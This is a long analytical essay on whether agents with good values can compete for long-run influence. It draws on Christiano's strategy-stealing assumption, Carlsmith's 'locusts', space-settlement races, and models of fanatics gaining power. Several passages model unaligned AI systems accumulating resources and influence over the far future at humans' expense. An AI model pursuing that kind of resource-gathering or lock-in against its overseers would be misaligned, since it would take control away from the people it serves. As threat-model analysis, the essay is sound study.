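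A small difference in willingness to act cruelly adds up over a career. Suppose 1% of recruits are ruthless, and every promotion requires a cruel act that ruthless people always agree to and everyone else agrees to half the time. Each promotion then doubles the odds that an official is ruthless, so 24% of officials are ruthless after five promotions and 56% after seven. If colleagues decide promotions instead, and accept ruthless people half as often as others, only about 0.03% of officials are ruthless after five promotions. Hayek's argument therefore depends on what an institution requires people to do. It is much weaker for democracies with large welfare states, many of which have kept free elections and independent courts since he wrote.

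In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that malevolent traits can help people seize power, and that new technology might let a malevolent dictator keep it permanently. By malevolent traits they mean strong tendencies toward manipulation, narcissism, psychopathy (a lack of empathy and remorse) and sadism. They give Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples of leaders with such traits who caused some of the worst disasters in history. Among other things, they propose developing tests for malevolence that people can't cheat.

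Althaus and Baumann's concern holds even if malevolent people are no more successful than others on average. Suppose 1% of leaders are malevolent, there are 200 countries, and each country changes its leader every five years. A new malevolent leader would then take office somewhere about every two and a half years. If one of them could make his rule permanent, the advantage honest people usually have in business would hardly matter.

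### Income and children

Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2018), in *Generosity pays*, found that generous people tend to have higher incomes and more children than selfish people. The research, led by Kimmo Eriksson of Stockholm University, used four surveys from Europe and the United States, which covered nearly 60,000 people according to Dolan (2018), in *Study finds selfish people have fewer children and earn less money*. The researchers counted people as less selfish if they did things like volunteering, giving to charity or offering their seat on a bus.

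Two of the surveys followed the same people over time. According to Pacific Standard's *Altruists Make More Money and Have More Kids*, the researchers compared how much British people gave and volunteered in 2010 with their incomes and families in 2016. The more altruistic people had gained more income and more children. In a 14-year American survey, the most altruistic quarter had the highest incomes and the most children. In the other two surveys, however, moderately generous people earned the most. The researchers suggest that very altruistic people may choose low-paid jobs that let them help others.

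The results about children are relevant to the idea that altruists could increase their influence by having larger families. But people who are good with others may find it easier to form lasting relationships, and people who dislike sacrifice may want fewer children. Neither explanation involves wanting to shape the future. The researchers doubted that these differences in family size are making society less selfish, because norms and institutions probably affect selfish behaviour more than genes do.

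A much broader study found a similar pattern for income. *Prosociality predicts labor market success around the world* (Kosse and Tincani, 2020) used answers from about 80,000 people in 76 countries and combined measures of altruism, trust and willingness to return favours into one prosociality score. A person whose score was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average person and someone above 84% of the population, had a household income about 8% higher. Adjusting for age, gender and maths skill reduced the difference to about 6%.

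The gains were smaller near the top. Compared with the least prosocial quarter of people, the next quarter had about 9% more income, the third 17% more, and the most prosocial 21% more. This fits the example of the woman who gains partners by asking for less but eventually has as many as she can use. The results for the separate measures also fit the theory of repeated games. People one standard deviation more willing to return favours had about 8% more income, while the same difference in altruism went with 6% more, and in trust with under 2% more.

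None of this shows that kindness makes people rich. Kosse and Tincani say they can't tell cause from effect, and people with more money can more easily give it away. In *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences*, Vanags, Cutler and colleagues (2025) describe a similar link across 76 countries between people's finances and how prosocial they are.

*People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* (Wu, 2025) reports an analysis of 471 studies with 2.34 million participants. Higher-class people were only slightly more prosocial, and the difference was larger for acts that required giving something up than for good intentions. This suggests that they have more to give rather than better aims. In the few studies that tested whether being observed mattered, they were more prosocial only when others could see them, as we would expect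 if the reward goes to people who look generous.

Even if prosociality raises income by 8%, prosocial people wouldn't necessarily take over. A group that starts with 1% of all income and gains 8% would have about 1.08% and stay there. For its share to keep growing, members would have to save the extra money, or the advantage would have to increase every year. A patient saver whose wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than other people's would overtake a one-time gain of 8% in about four years.

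### Who gets power at work

Income is a poor measure of influence, since a well-paid lawyer may have little say in how her firm runs. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, measured power more directly. They gave personality tests to American students and, about 14 years later, asked them about their rank, their influence over decisions, and whether they could reward or punish subordinates. One study had 457 participants, and a second had 214, who were also rated by 540 of their coworkers.

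Disagreeable people were no more powerful than anyone else. This held for both men and women, and in harsh workplaces as well as friendly ones. A person who was one standard deviation more disagreeable had 0.045 standard deviations more power in the first study and 0.020 more in the second, both too small to distinguish from zero. The corresponding figures for extraversion were about 0.25 and 0.24.

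The second study suggests why. Disagreeable people intimidated their colleagues more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which was associated with having less. The two effects, about +0.11 and −0.16, roughly cancelled out. Anderson and colleagues conclude that workplaces don't reward nasty people but don't keep them out of powerful jobs either.

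The success of extraverts is not entirely reassuring, because dominance may be part of what helps them rise. *Cheating at the Top* notes that dominance is one part of extraversion, and reports that it explains dishonesty more consistently than social power does. If dominance does help people rise, those who gain power may be somewhat more dishonest, even where they aren't nastier. However, the extraverts in Anderson and colleagues' second study were also more generous and more competent than their coworkers.

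Psychopathic traits may slightly help people become leaders. Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords*, combined the results of earlier research on psychopathy and leadership. Iowa State University (2018) reports that across 92 studies, people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but the link was weak. Medical News Today adds that they were slightly less effective as leaders. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers say that women are penalised for such behaviour, while selection does not screen out men with psychopathic tendencies at all.

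In *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012) combined 245 samples totaling 43,907 people and found that manipulative and psychopathic people did their jobs worse. If such people still become leaders slightly more often, those who choose leaders are probably responding to something other than performance, such as confidence or charm.

Even a weak correlation between disagreeableness and power could matter among the most powerful people. Anderson and colleagues' first result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.04 to 0.14. If it is 0.14, and both disagreeableness and power follow a bell curve, the most disagreeable 2.3% of people would make up about 6% of the most powerful one in a thousand and about 9% of the most powerful one in a million. A study of a few hundred graduates can't rule this out. If the true correlation is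 slightly below zero, such people would be rarer among the most powerful than elsewhere.

### From offices to governments

Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that his findings don't directly address electoral politics. He expected some parallels, because politicians also need allies and toxic behaviour makes allies harder to keep. A dictator needs allies too, at least in the army and the police, but he can keep them with fear and a share of the spoils. People who dislike him also can't leave for a rival the way employees can.

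The studies of income and work took place mostly where laws prevent people from getting ahead by violence, and where a cheat usually has to keep dealing with people who know what he did. The merchants' game shows why these conditions matter. Suppose one merchant gets a single chance to gain 1,000 units by cheating instead of 5, perhaps because she could seize the whole port. She will stay honest only if the chance of another deal is at least 99.8%. If owning the port means that nobody can punish her afterwards, she will cheat however likely another deal is. Years of honest dealing may even have put her in a position to seize the port.

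The evidence supports a modest advantage for cooperative people in ordinary careers, and perhaps in politics where voters and courts can remove those who abuse their power. We can infer little from it about who would win a struggle for control of a state, and even less if the outcome would be permanent.

People who care about the far future face a further difficulty, because much of the benefit of being generous comes from people who can return the favour or tell others about it, and nobody born a thousand years from now can do either. If a woman puts her money into a fund for those people, her neighbours may notice only that she gave nothing to the local hospital. She might do better to support the hospital as well, but that would leave less money for the fund.

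## Whether good agents compete at a disadvantage

Rivals of good people can also save, trade and keep promises, and some will do things that good people refuse to do. Christiano's parity argument is that agents with good values can still compete successfully, because any agent that plans ahead has reason to gather resources, whatever its goals.

Parity also limits what altruists can gain. Suppose altruists with long-range aims own 1% of all wealth, people with other long-range aims own 4%, and everyone else lives for the near term. If the wealth of both long-range groups grows 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, the two groups eventually own nearly everything. The altruists' share approaches only 20%, because they still own a quarter as much as the other long-range group.

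### Why the past looks different

History doesn't look much like a contest among planners, and Christiano attributed this to short-range drives and value drift. Hares with stronger drives to eat and mate leave more young, though no hare is trying to increase the number of hares. Christiano saw a similar pattern in organisations. Those that value expansion for its own sake can expand aggressively, while those that value it only as a means to something else have trouble expanding without compromising their values. For example, a school that could help far more children by opening a hundred branches may have to put salesmen in charge of its teachers to do so.

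Value drift adds up over generations. If each generation of a foundation's staff keeps 90% of the founder's aims that it inherits, about 35% will remain after ten generations. A computer program, by contrast, can compare several copies of itself and correct any differences. If each copying had a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected error, a line of copies would have a 99% chance of being intact after ten thousand generations.

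Christiano expected machine intelligence to remove both obstacles, partly because people could choose each new system's values directly. Selection would then favour agents that care about the distant future, regardless of what they want that future to be like.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this idea in a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?* He distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values protect. When parents hire a guard, the guard does the work, the parents' love directs it, and the children benefit even if they can't fight. Carlsmith thinks that biological humans will be hopelessly uncompetitive as workers once machines can do everything, but that human values could still compete if machines worked to promote them.

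Making machines pursue what is good may be harder than making them pursue something easy to measure, such as clicks. AI alignment researchers try to reduce this extra difficulty. Carlsmith supposes that they succeed completely, and asks whether agents with good values would still be at a disadvantage because of what those values require.

### Copying a rival's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) states the parity argument more precisely. The assumption is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount. An AI is unaligned if its goals differ from those that people wanted it to have. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that its owner can use it for many different ends, as they can with money but not with a machine that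 makes only paperclips.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games like noughts and crosses. Suppose the player who goes second had a method that always won. The first player could make any opening mark, then pretend to be going second and follow the same method. An extra mark never hurts in this game, so the first player would always win too. The players can't both win, so no such method exists. The proof requires both players to have the same moves available, which may not be true of agents with different values, such as a humanitarian and a warlord.

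Even if the assumption is true, good agents can only expect to keep their share, so a group with 1% of all resources would go on having about 1%. To end up with more, it needs either something its competitors lack, such as patience, or a trade in which they give up resources they hardly value. The assumption implies that it could then keep what it gained.

In the discussion below the essay, Christiano said he meant it as an assumption for the sake of argument. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, objected that people might keep their influence and still lose most of what they want, for example if they need to act quickly. He also pointed out that people can't copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand.

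Christiano and Wei Dai also disagreed about people who care only a little about the long run. Suppose people own 50 of 100 units of resources and set aside 5 for distant purposes, while unaligned AI systems own the other 50 and devote all of them to distant purposes. People then control 5 of the 55 units that will shape the far future, or about 9%. Christiano called this a one-time advantage for the AI systems, because people could keep their 9% share afterwards. Wei Dai replied that a one-time loss could still mean losing much of the universe's potential value. The example supports him, since people lose about four-fifths of their influence over the far future at the outset.

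### Arms races and locusts

Carlsmith thinks writers on this subject often confuse two dangers. One is a race that leaves everyone worse off than they could be. Suppose two countries have 100 units each and spend 40 on weapons, only because they fear each other. If both cut their spending to 10, they would be just as safe and would each have 30 more units for other things. The race wastes resources without making either country more powerful than the other. Both would like to stop, so an enforceable agreement solves the problem. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this, partly because better technology may make promises easier to enforce.

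The other danger is a rival whose values give it an edge. Carlsmith's main example is "locusts", agents that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Settlers who want to fill a new galaxy with happy people, or even with paperclips, have a reason to preserve its resources, while locusts would burn the whole galaxy to travel to the next one 1% faster.

Settlers who want happy people and settlers who want paperclips would both prefer to expand more slowly and waste less, so they can make a deal. Locusts have no reason to make such a deal, because they want to burn resources and gain nothing from slowing down. If they also like building weapons, nobody can negotiate them out of an arms race either.

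Such rivals may be unlikely ever to exist. Carlsmith admits that he searched through all possible values for one that enjoys exactly what everyone else would make sacrifices to avoid, which he calls "a little cheat-sy". But he also sees some pressure towards such values. If agents that love growth for its own sake have a slight advantage over those that see it as a means to an end, each round of competition will favour agents that are a bit more like locusts. The organisations Christiano describes, which value expansion for its own sake, are a mild case of this.

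### Two settlers at different speeds

A simple calculation shows how much an edge in speed matters. Suppose good settlers and locusts start a distance D apart, expand in all directions at constant speeds, and keep whatever they reach first. The locusts are 1% faster. The good settlers then get every place that is less than 99% as far from their home as it is from the locusts' home. These places form a sphere with a radius of

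0.99D/(1 − 0.99²)

which is about 50D. The locusts get everything outside it. If the difference in speed is a small fraction s, the radius is about D/(2s).

The good settlers' share of the universe then depends on D. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a study of how quickly a civilisation could settle the universe, puts the farthest anyone can ever reach at about 15 billion light years, because the universe's expansion carries anything beyond that out of range. The table shows how much of a region of that radius the slower side would get if the two sides started 10 light years apart, a typical distance between neighbouring star systems that might interest them.

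| Difference in speed | Radius of the slower side's sphere | Slower side's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 light years | almost nothing |
| One part in a billion | 5 billion light years | 4% |
| One part in 10 billion | 50 billion light years | 44% |
| One part in a trillion | 5 trillion light years | just under 50% |

If they started a billion light years apart instead, the slower side would get about 44% even if the locusts were 1% faster.

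If both sides start from the same place, the faster one reaches everything first, however small the difference in speed. Sandberg comes to a similar conclusion about two groups from one species that can see each other's plans. The group with more resources sends a probe to every target the other has chosen and uses its extra resources to make its probes faster. A group with 51% of the resources could therefore claim everything. This is much worse for the side with less than in the savings examples, where a small lead in wealth stays small if both sides earn the same return.

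The poorer group could avoid this by sending a small number of very fast probes to the best targets and keeping its choice secret. If collisions with dust limit how fast any probe can safely go, extra resources stop helping once both sides reach that speed, and luck decides who arrives first.

Stopping to think can also reduce a civilisation's influence. Suppose two civilisations 10 light years apart can both travel at close to the speed of light, but one spends five years deciding what it values before it launches. It ends up with about a quarter of the distant universe instead of half. If it waits ten years, the other arrives before it has left home. But if they are a billion light years apart, a thousand years of reflection barely reduces its share.

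Waiting can even help a civilisation whose technology is still improving. Sandberg calculates that on a journey of a billion light years at close to the speed of light, a speed increase of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. He also finds that a civilisation can expand effectively by settling nearby places slowly at first and using their resources to launch faster probes at distant ones. If patient settlers used this method, my assumption of constant speeds would be wrong.

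 The calculation also leaves out other settlers, accidents on the way, and war.

Whether settlers can keep what they reach depends on whether defence is easier than attack. Sandberg assumes it is, because defenders about to lose a star system could destroy its resources and leave the invader with a net loss. This might not deter locusts happy for anyone to burn the resources. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought defence was perhaps 80% likely to be favoured in space, and so expected that letting locusts compete freely would lose only about 20% of the future's value. But Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about space warfare.

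A commenter on the talk also raised the possibility of vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would destroy everything it reached. If someone with few resources could trigger it, settlers could lose everything even if nobody could conquer them.

### How much would burn

Good values might slow settlers down very little. A probe that can cross between galaxies and build copies of itself must already carry a huge amount of information. Adding an instruction to create happy lives once there is nowhere left to go would hardly change its weight. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the good settlers in the table would still get almost half of everything.

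They would also have to burn resources for speed whenever the locusts did, but they could stop once little was left to claim. If they burned everything in the inner half of the distance they will eventually cover and preserved everything beyond it, they would keep seven-eighths of their resources, because the inner half contains only an eighth of the volume. This works only if they can tell when to stop and nobody they care about lives in the part they burn.

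Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, is less optimistic. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems, so each belongs to whoever lands first. He also assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, and that colonization goes on long enough for the fastest colonists to dominate the frontier. In his model, colonies at the frontier send out many probes, but on average only one per colony survives to found a new colony.

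Colonists can travel faster if they accept slower growth in the number of colonies. Suppose each colony launches 1,000 seeds and ten survive. Another group could launch faster but less reliable seeds, of which only one in 1,000 survives. That group would still replace each old colony with a new one, and it would pull ahead. Speeds at the frontier stop rising only when nobody can go faster without dying out. Colonists there have no resources to spare for music or happy lives, unless these also help them travel.

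Hanson expects few colonists to stay behind, and he thinks they might leave large amounts of resources unused. Settlers who don't mind arriving late could then use what was left. In 1998 Wei Dai suggested to him that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson (1998) replied online that he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long, but that someone would need to work out a model to see.

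The result also depends on how many times colonists stop and start again. If they travel 10 light years at a time, it takes 100 million trips to cross a billion light years. A trait that improves a lineage's odds against its rivals by one part in a million on each trip would then improve them by a factor of more than 10⁴³ over the whole journey. If they travel 100 million light years at a time, ten trips are enough, and the same trait makes almost no difference. Sandberg contrasts Hanson's short trips with a plan to launch probes directly at distant galaxies. If there are few generations and the copying is careful, the values that spread are probably close to those of whoever launched the probes.

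Hanson (2008) argues that the mix of personalities among our descendants on the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In nature, genes cooperate within a body and creatures within a tribe, but there is little cooperation on larger scales. Hanson thinks that if our descendants are no better at cooperating on those scales, biologists' methods for predicting which behaviour survives should apply to them too.

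*The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how unrestrained evolution could go on producing complex and intelligent organisations while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. For example, firms might replace conscious workers with unconscious ones that cost slightly less. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changes which traits lead to success. A tax on unconscious workers would do this if it were large enough to cancel the saving.

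The good settlers with their probes avoid Bostrom's problem because they can put off everything they care about. They can compete just as locusts do for a billion years and create happy lives afterwards. A firm whose workers enjoy their lives has to pay for this every year, and it may go bankrupt before the competition ends.

### Costs that can't wait

Protecting people who need it now is an example of spending that can't wait. Carlsmith suggests that good agents may be at a disadvantage because they have to look after frail biological humans. The size of the disadvantage depends on whether this spending grows with the agents' wealth. Suppose two groups start with 100 units each and earn 5% a year, but one spends 1 unit a year on protecting people. Its share of the total falls to about 44%, or 80% as much as the other group has, and then levels off. If it instead spends 1% of its wealth every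 year, it has less than 1% of the total after 500 years. Rivals could also take these people hostage to extort the agents who protect them.

Moral rules can put agents at a similar disadvantage. Carlsmith mentions agents who refuse to lie, cheat or steal even when doing so would help them win. A milder example is refusing to own tobacco companies. If many investors refuse, the shares become cheaper relative to the companies' profits, and whoever buys them earns a higher return. Suppose patient savers have the 2-point yearly advantage from the earlier wealth examples, but their principles lower their return by half a point. They would then take about 306 years instead of 230 to go from 1% of all wealth to half. If their principles lowered their return by 2 points, their share of wealth would not grow.

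Principles also earn trust, so in ordinary business they may be only a small disadvantage overall, or even an advantage. Agents with bad values can also have rules that limit them. For example, a sect that wants a temple on every planet may refuse to work one day in seven. Carlsmith accepts that good agents have no special disadvantage against such rivals. However, good agents are at a disadvantage against a rival with no rules, especially when a single betrayal would decide the contest.

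Even an agent with no fixed rules may dislike what a winning strategy does to people. Suppose forced labour would raise a group's share of the future from 40% to 60%, and that each group values a percentage point of its own share at 1 unit. A group that doesn't care about the workers gains 20 units. A group that thinks their suffering is as bad as losing 30 units will refuse and fall behind. A group that thinks it is only as bad as losing 10 will use forced labour too, for a net gain of 10. That group keeps up with its rival, but the future is worse than one would expect from the group's share of resources.

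We don't know how often cruelty is the most effective strategy. Liberal societies have done well over the past century, but Carlsmith warns that a century is a short time and that people have tried only a few of the possible political systems. An untried, more oppressive system might be more competitive.

Some agents may also save money by not caring what their successors value. Suppose it costs half a percentage point of growth a year to prevent value drift. A group that doesn't bother will grow faster, but its original values won't gain much from this, because its successors will come to want other things. Good agents who pay to prevent drift still lose influence to those successors, whatever they want. (Some values may also be easier than others to persuade people of.)

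### Hesitation

Carlsmith notes that an agent can have an advantage over more thoughtful competitors because it is less reflective or cautious, even if it is making a mistake by its own standards. For example, it might adopt a strategy that causes terrible suffering and never ask itself whether this is acceptable, though it would be horrified if it did.

Crawford argues that people who care about the long term and share Christiano's values would hesitate to take extreme or irreversible action. They are more sensitive to the stakes and more aware that they could be wrong about the consequences, and they know that they might reject their present values after more thought. They are therefore less likely than others to lock in their values when they have the chance.

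Crawford points out that people with short-term goals can shape the distant future without trying to lock anything in, for example by redesigning institutions to serve their own interests. He also cites Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement. He thinks Trump is probably best described as having short-term goals, yet the decision could have had large long-term effects.

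Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone takes an irreversible step that settles the future. A group that spends ten years deciding what to do has about a 35% chance of finishing while the choice is still open. If it spends thirty years, the chance falls to about 4%.

Caution can also help a group survive. A reckless group with a 5% chance of destroying itself each year has only about an 8% chance of lasting fifty years, and more careful groups can take over what it leaves behind. But this helps them only if they survive the disaster, and an engineered plague, unlike a failed investment, could kill everyone.

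It is therefore hard to say in general whether good agents are more competitive than others. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but not on land. Hesitation is probably an advantage where mistakes are common and affect only those who make them, and a disadvantage where the first to act wins everything.

### The price of restraining competition

If a rival's values give it an advantage, the usual response is to stop such rivals from appearing or becoming powerful. Carlsmith mentions banning the creation of agents with locust-like values, and limiting space settlement, population growth, new technology and weapons. He finds this approach frightening and compares it to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

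Whoever enforces these limits would need enormous power and could abuse it. The result might be totalitarian, or just stagnant and incompetent, like a guild that keeps out newcomers who would do the job better. The enforcers would also have to prevent competition within their own ranks from rewarding the traits they were trying to suppress. They would need to leave people enough freedom to learn and change their minds, or they might lock in their own mistakes.

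Suppose a free contest is worth 100 if defence is favoured in space and nothing if it isn't, because locusts then take everything. Suppose also that restraint is worth 100 if it works and nothing if it leads to tyranny. The commenter estimates an 80% chance that defence is favoured, which makes a free contest worth 80 on average, so restraint is better only if it has more than an 80% chance of working. If the chance that defence is favoured were 30%, that threshold would fall to 30%.

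A world of locusts might also be worth something. Carlsmith points out that successful locusts would probably have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would contain plenty of consciousness. He is more doubtful that it would contain pleasure, or kindness to the weak, who have nothing to offer in return. If a locust world is worth 20 instead of nothing, a free contest at the commenter's odds is worth 84, and restraint needs more than an 84% chance of working.

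Narrower limits would be less risky. A member of Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing all values except those of locusts. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if the other disadvantages of good values turned out to be minor. Another audience member compared his conclusion to the way liberal democracies restrain capitalism in particular ways without abolishing it. Carlsmith said his view wasn't far from that. He thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint, at least on locusts, despite the risks.

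Someone may gain the power to impose such limits anyway. According to Reducing Suffering's *The Future of Darwinism*, Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, a single agency that makes decisions at the highest level. The people running a singleton could use it to ban locusts, but they could also use it to ban everyone else.

Limits on settlement would have to come early, because a probe that left years ago at close to the speed of light can't easily be caught. The limits also wouldn't bind aliens, and another member of the audience worried that a civilisation that restrained itself would lose to one that hadn't. Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that there are no aliens within reach. Even if locusts a billion light years away set out when we did and travelled 1% faster, we would still get about 44% of the region in the earlier calculation.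 If locusts with the same speed advantage set out from Earth, we would get nothing.

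## Whether the values that win would be good ones

Many people already care about the distant future, and they want very different things from it. Suppose saving, trade and competition eventually give these people most of the world's resources. Whether the future is then good depends on whether Christiano is right to assume that their values are, on the whole, good enough.

### A factor of ten

Christiano guessed that a mixture of humanity's long-term interests would be worse than his own values by a factor of perhaps 10, and probably not 1,000. He called this an empirical question that he wasn't well equipped to answer.

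The guess assumes that people's moral views would end up fairly close together after reflection, and that people would bargain successfully over their remaining disagreements. If their views diverged after reflection, or the bargaining failed, the factor would be larger.

Some of Christiano's optimism came from attitudes that not everyone shares. He cares more about the values he has because he is human than about those he picked up in childhood, and he feels he owes some support to the values of his peers. Someone who believes her upbringing taught her the one true faith would probably judge a mixture of everyone's values much more harshly.

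The factor also doesn't show which groups do good and which do harm. Suppose a future run entirely on Christiano's values would be worth 100. If people who share his values get a tenth of all resources and the rest produces nothing he cares about, the future is worth 10. If fanatics then take another tenth of all resources from the rest, and do as much harm per unit as his allies do good, the total falls to zero.

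Some evidence suggests that people's stated moral views can be harsh. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and his co-authors report a survey of people in six countries on whether humans should build a hell, if none exists, to make evil people suffer terribly forever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, between 11% and 14% of respondents agreed and also said, in separate answers, that such suffering should last forever and that at least 1% of humanity deserves it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, between 19% and 25% gave all three answers.

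These numbers may greatly exaggerate what people would actually do. The questions were abstract, many answers were inconsistent, and only 1,084 of the 3,082 people surveyed met the researchers' criteria for inclusion. But the numbers are still evidence against the assumption that people's moral views are mild once we set aside their self-interest.

### Adding fanatics to the model

Crawford objects that many people who care about the distant future are religious fundamentalists, ultra-nationalists or followers of some other doctrine that Christiano would find appalling. He adds one such group, the fanatics, to the replicator equation. Future-focused people who roughly share Christiano's values (the well-meaning group) start with 1% of the population and have a growth rate of 1.5. The fanatics start with 0.2% but have a growth rate of 1.8. Everyone else has a growth rate of 1. The table shows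 the resulting shares.

| Period | Well-meaning group | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | almost none |

The well-meaning group starts out five times as large as the fanatics, but this ratio shrinks at a rate of 0.3 per period. The fanatics therefore overtake the well-meaning group after ln(5)/0.3, or about 5.4 periods, when each group has about 11%. The well-meaning group's share keeps growing for another three periods, because there are still many other people to displace. It peaks at about 20%, when the population's average growth rate reaches 1.5, and then declines. Without the fanatics, the well-meaning group would have had 60% after ten periods.

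At its peak, the well-meaning group has twenty times its starting share, so its influence is disproportionate. But if lock-in happened then, and the fanatics did as much harm per unit of resources as the well-meaning group did good, the future would be worth −30 on the scale where Christiano's own values would produce 100.

Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep growing faster than the well-meaning group forever. He also thinks it implausible that the well-meaning group would always grow faster than every fanatical group. In a second example, he starts the well-meaning group at 5% of the population and ten fanatical groups at 9.5% each. In each period, a different fanatical group grows at a rate of 2 while the other nine grow at 0.8. Some fanatical group is always growing faster than the well-meaning group, which grows at 1.5, but each fanatical group averages only 0.92.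 By the replicator equation, the well-meaning group has about 95% of the population after ten periods.

Intermittent growth changes the first example too. If the fanatics grow at 1.8 during crises and at 1 in quiet times, they win in the long run only if crises last more than five-eighths of the time. But the order of events can matter more than the average. If a crisis fills the first ten periods, the fanatics end it with a 71% share. The well-meaning group would overtake them again within three quiet periods, unless the fanatics used those periods to lock in their control.

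Crawford considers two reasons why the well-meaning group might grow faster over the long run. The first is that impartial concern for others is naturally appealing, while most people find openly fanatical doctrines hard to accept. The second is that well-meaning people currently tend to be closer to the forefront of technology. But he argues that in hard times, frightened or lonely people often want a simple doctrine and a group to belong to. Fanatics can also learn to use new technology, and new fanatical movements could arise among the people who develop it.

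The table gives the number of people in each group, but some people have more influence than others. Crawford suggests that well-meaning people may each have more influence because they hold more accurate beliefs and cooperate more readily, but that fanatics may have more because they seize power ruthlessly. If each well-meaning person has three times as much influence as each fanatic, the fanatics' total influence overtakes the well-meaning group's after about 9 periods instead of 5.4. An advantage of this kind delays this, but the growth rates still determine which group ends up with more influence.

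We should also ask why fanatics would grow quickly. In *Fanaticism*, Cassam (2021) discusses radical campaigners against slavery who called themselves fanatics. They don't count as fanatics in the sense used here, because their ideal was good, but they were zealous. People with good values can grow the same way as fanatics if fanatics grow quickly through dedication and loyalty to each other, but not if they do so by killing their opponents.

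### How much power fanatics might get

Crawford's starting share of 0.2% is only an illustration. Althaus and his co-authors estimate that between 500 million and 1 billion people, or 6–12% of humanity, could count as ideological fanatics. They define fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their doctrine, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including violence. The estimate relies mostly on surveys about support for ideological violence, and a different cutoff would change it a lot.

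Fanatics control much less than you would expect from their numbers. Althaus and his co-authors name only three authoritarian states that fanatics clearly govern: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together these have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its output.

Fanatics also have lasting weaknesses. They reject evidence that contradicts their doctrine, which leads to bad science and bad strategy. For example, Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime dismissed relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". Fanatics of different kinds usually see each other as enemies, and talented people leave countries ruled by fanatics. But a fanatical government can let its weapons scientists think freely while everyone else must follow the doctrine, and it can steal technology from more open societies.

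However, fanatics are more willing to attempt coups and to make threats that others believe. They may also share the traits that Christiano expects selection to favour. Many have plans for the next thousand years, and religious fundamentalists tend to have more children than secular people. Althaus and his co-authors admit that Hitler and Mao were often impatient in practice, but selection for patience would remove only the impatient fanatics.

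They think fanatics are more likely to lose altogether than to take over the world, but could keep a small part of it permanently. If defence is easier than attack in space, as Sandberg assumes, the advantage that protects good settlers from locusts would also protect a fanatical regime from everyone else. With even 1% of the reachable universe, such a regime could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

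Estimates of these risks differ widely, partly because they cover different outcomes. Stephen Clare, in an article for 80,000 Hours, puts the chance that a totalitarian regime will control the whole world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. He argues that other countries would have strong reasons to resist such a regime. Althaus, in *David Althaus's Shortform*, agrees that control of the whole world is very unlikely, but thinks there may be more than a 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a significant part of the universe and cause enormous suffering there.

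Althaus points out that autocratic governments often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s. He also notes that autocracies produce perhaps 20–25% of the world's output today, so a naive extrapolation would give them that share of the future. But most autocracies aren't fanatical, and the same extrapolation gives the three fanatical states discussed earlier 0.5%.

Fanatics are a particular problem for Christiano's estimate because he assumed that bargaining would succeed. Many fanatics regard compromise as betrayal, and some have goals that make it impossible. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom could share one world, but no arrangement could satisfy both the Nazis and the Jews they wanted to kill.

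One reader of the essay objected that Genghis Khan committed atrocities without needing much ideology, and that spreading power more widely would do more good than opposing fanaticism. The reply was that mere conquerors would have no reason to make anyone suffer forever and would in principle be open to trade.

### Whether argument favours better views

Persuasion could spread good values much faster than saving could. If a view's following grows 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, it takes 46 years to go from 1% to half, compared with 230 years for the patient savers, whose advantage is 2 points. The hope is that true or impartial moral views have such an advantage because the arguments for them are better.

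A lot of apparent moral disagreement is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Better information could settle such disputes, and very capable AI advisers could point out errors in reasoning that people have missed for centuries. Many societies have also turned against slavery and accepted equal rights for women, and most dictatorships now at least pretend to be democracies. According to Forethought, a surprising number of people who read drafts of its essay thought that under good conditions even a global dictator would probably work out what was best and do it.

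Forethought itself doubts that most people will converge on the right view and act on it. People with different ideals agree on the value of health and money today because both are useful for almost anything. They may disagree much more once everyone has plenty of both and can pursue their ideals directly. For example, someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasant experiences might design a life of undifferentiated bliss, while someone who thinks it consists of getting what you want might see that life as almost worthless, since a person living it may hardly want anything.

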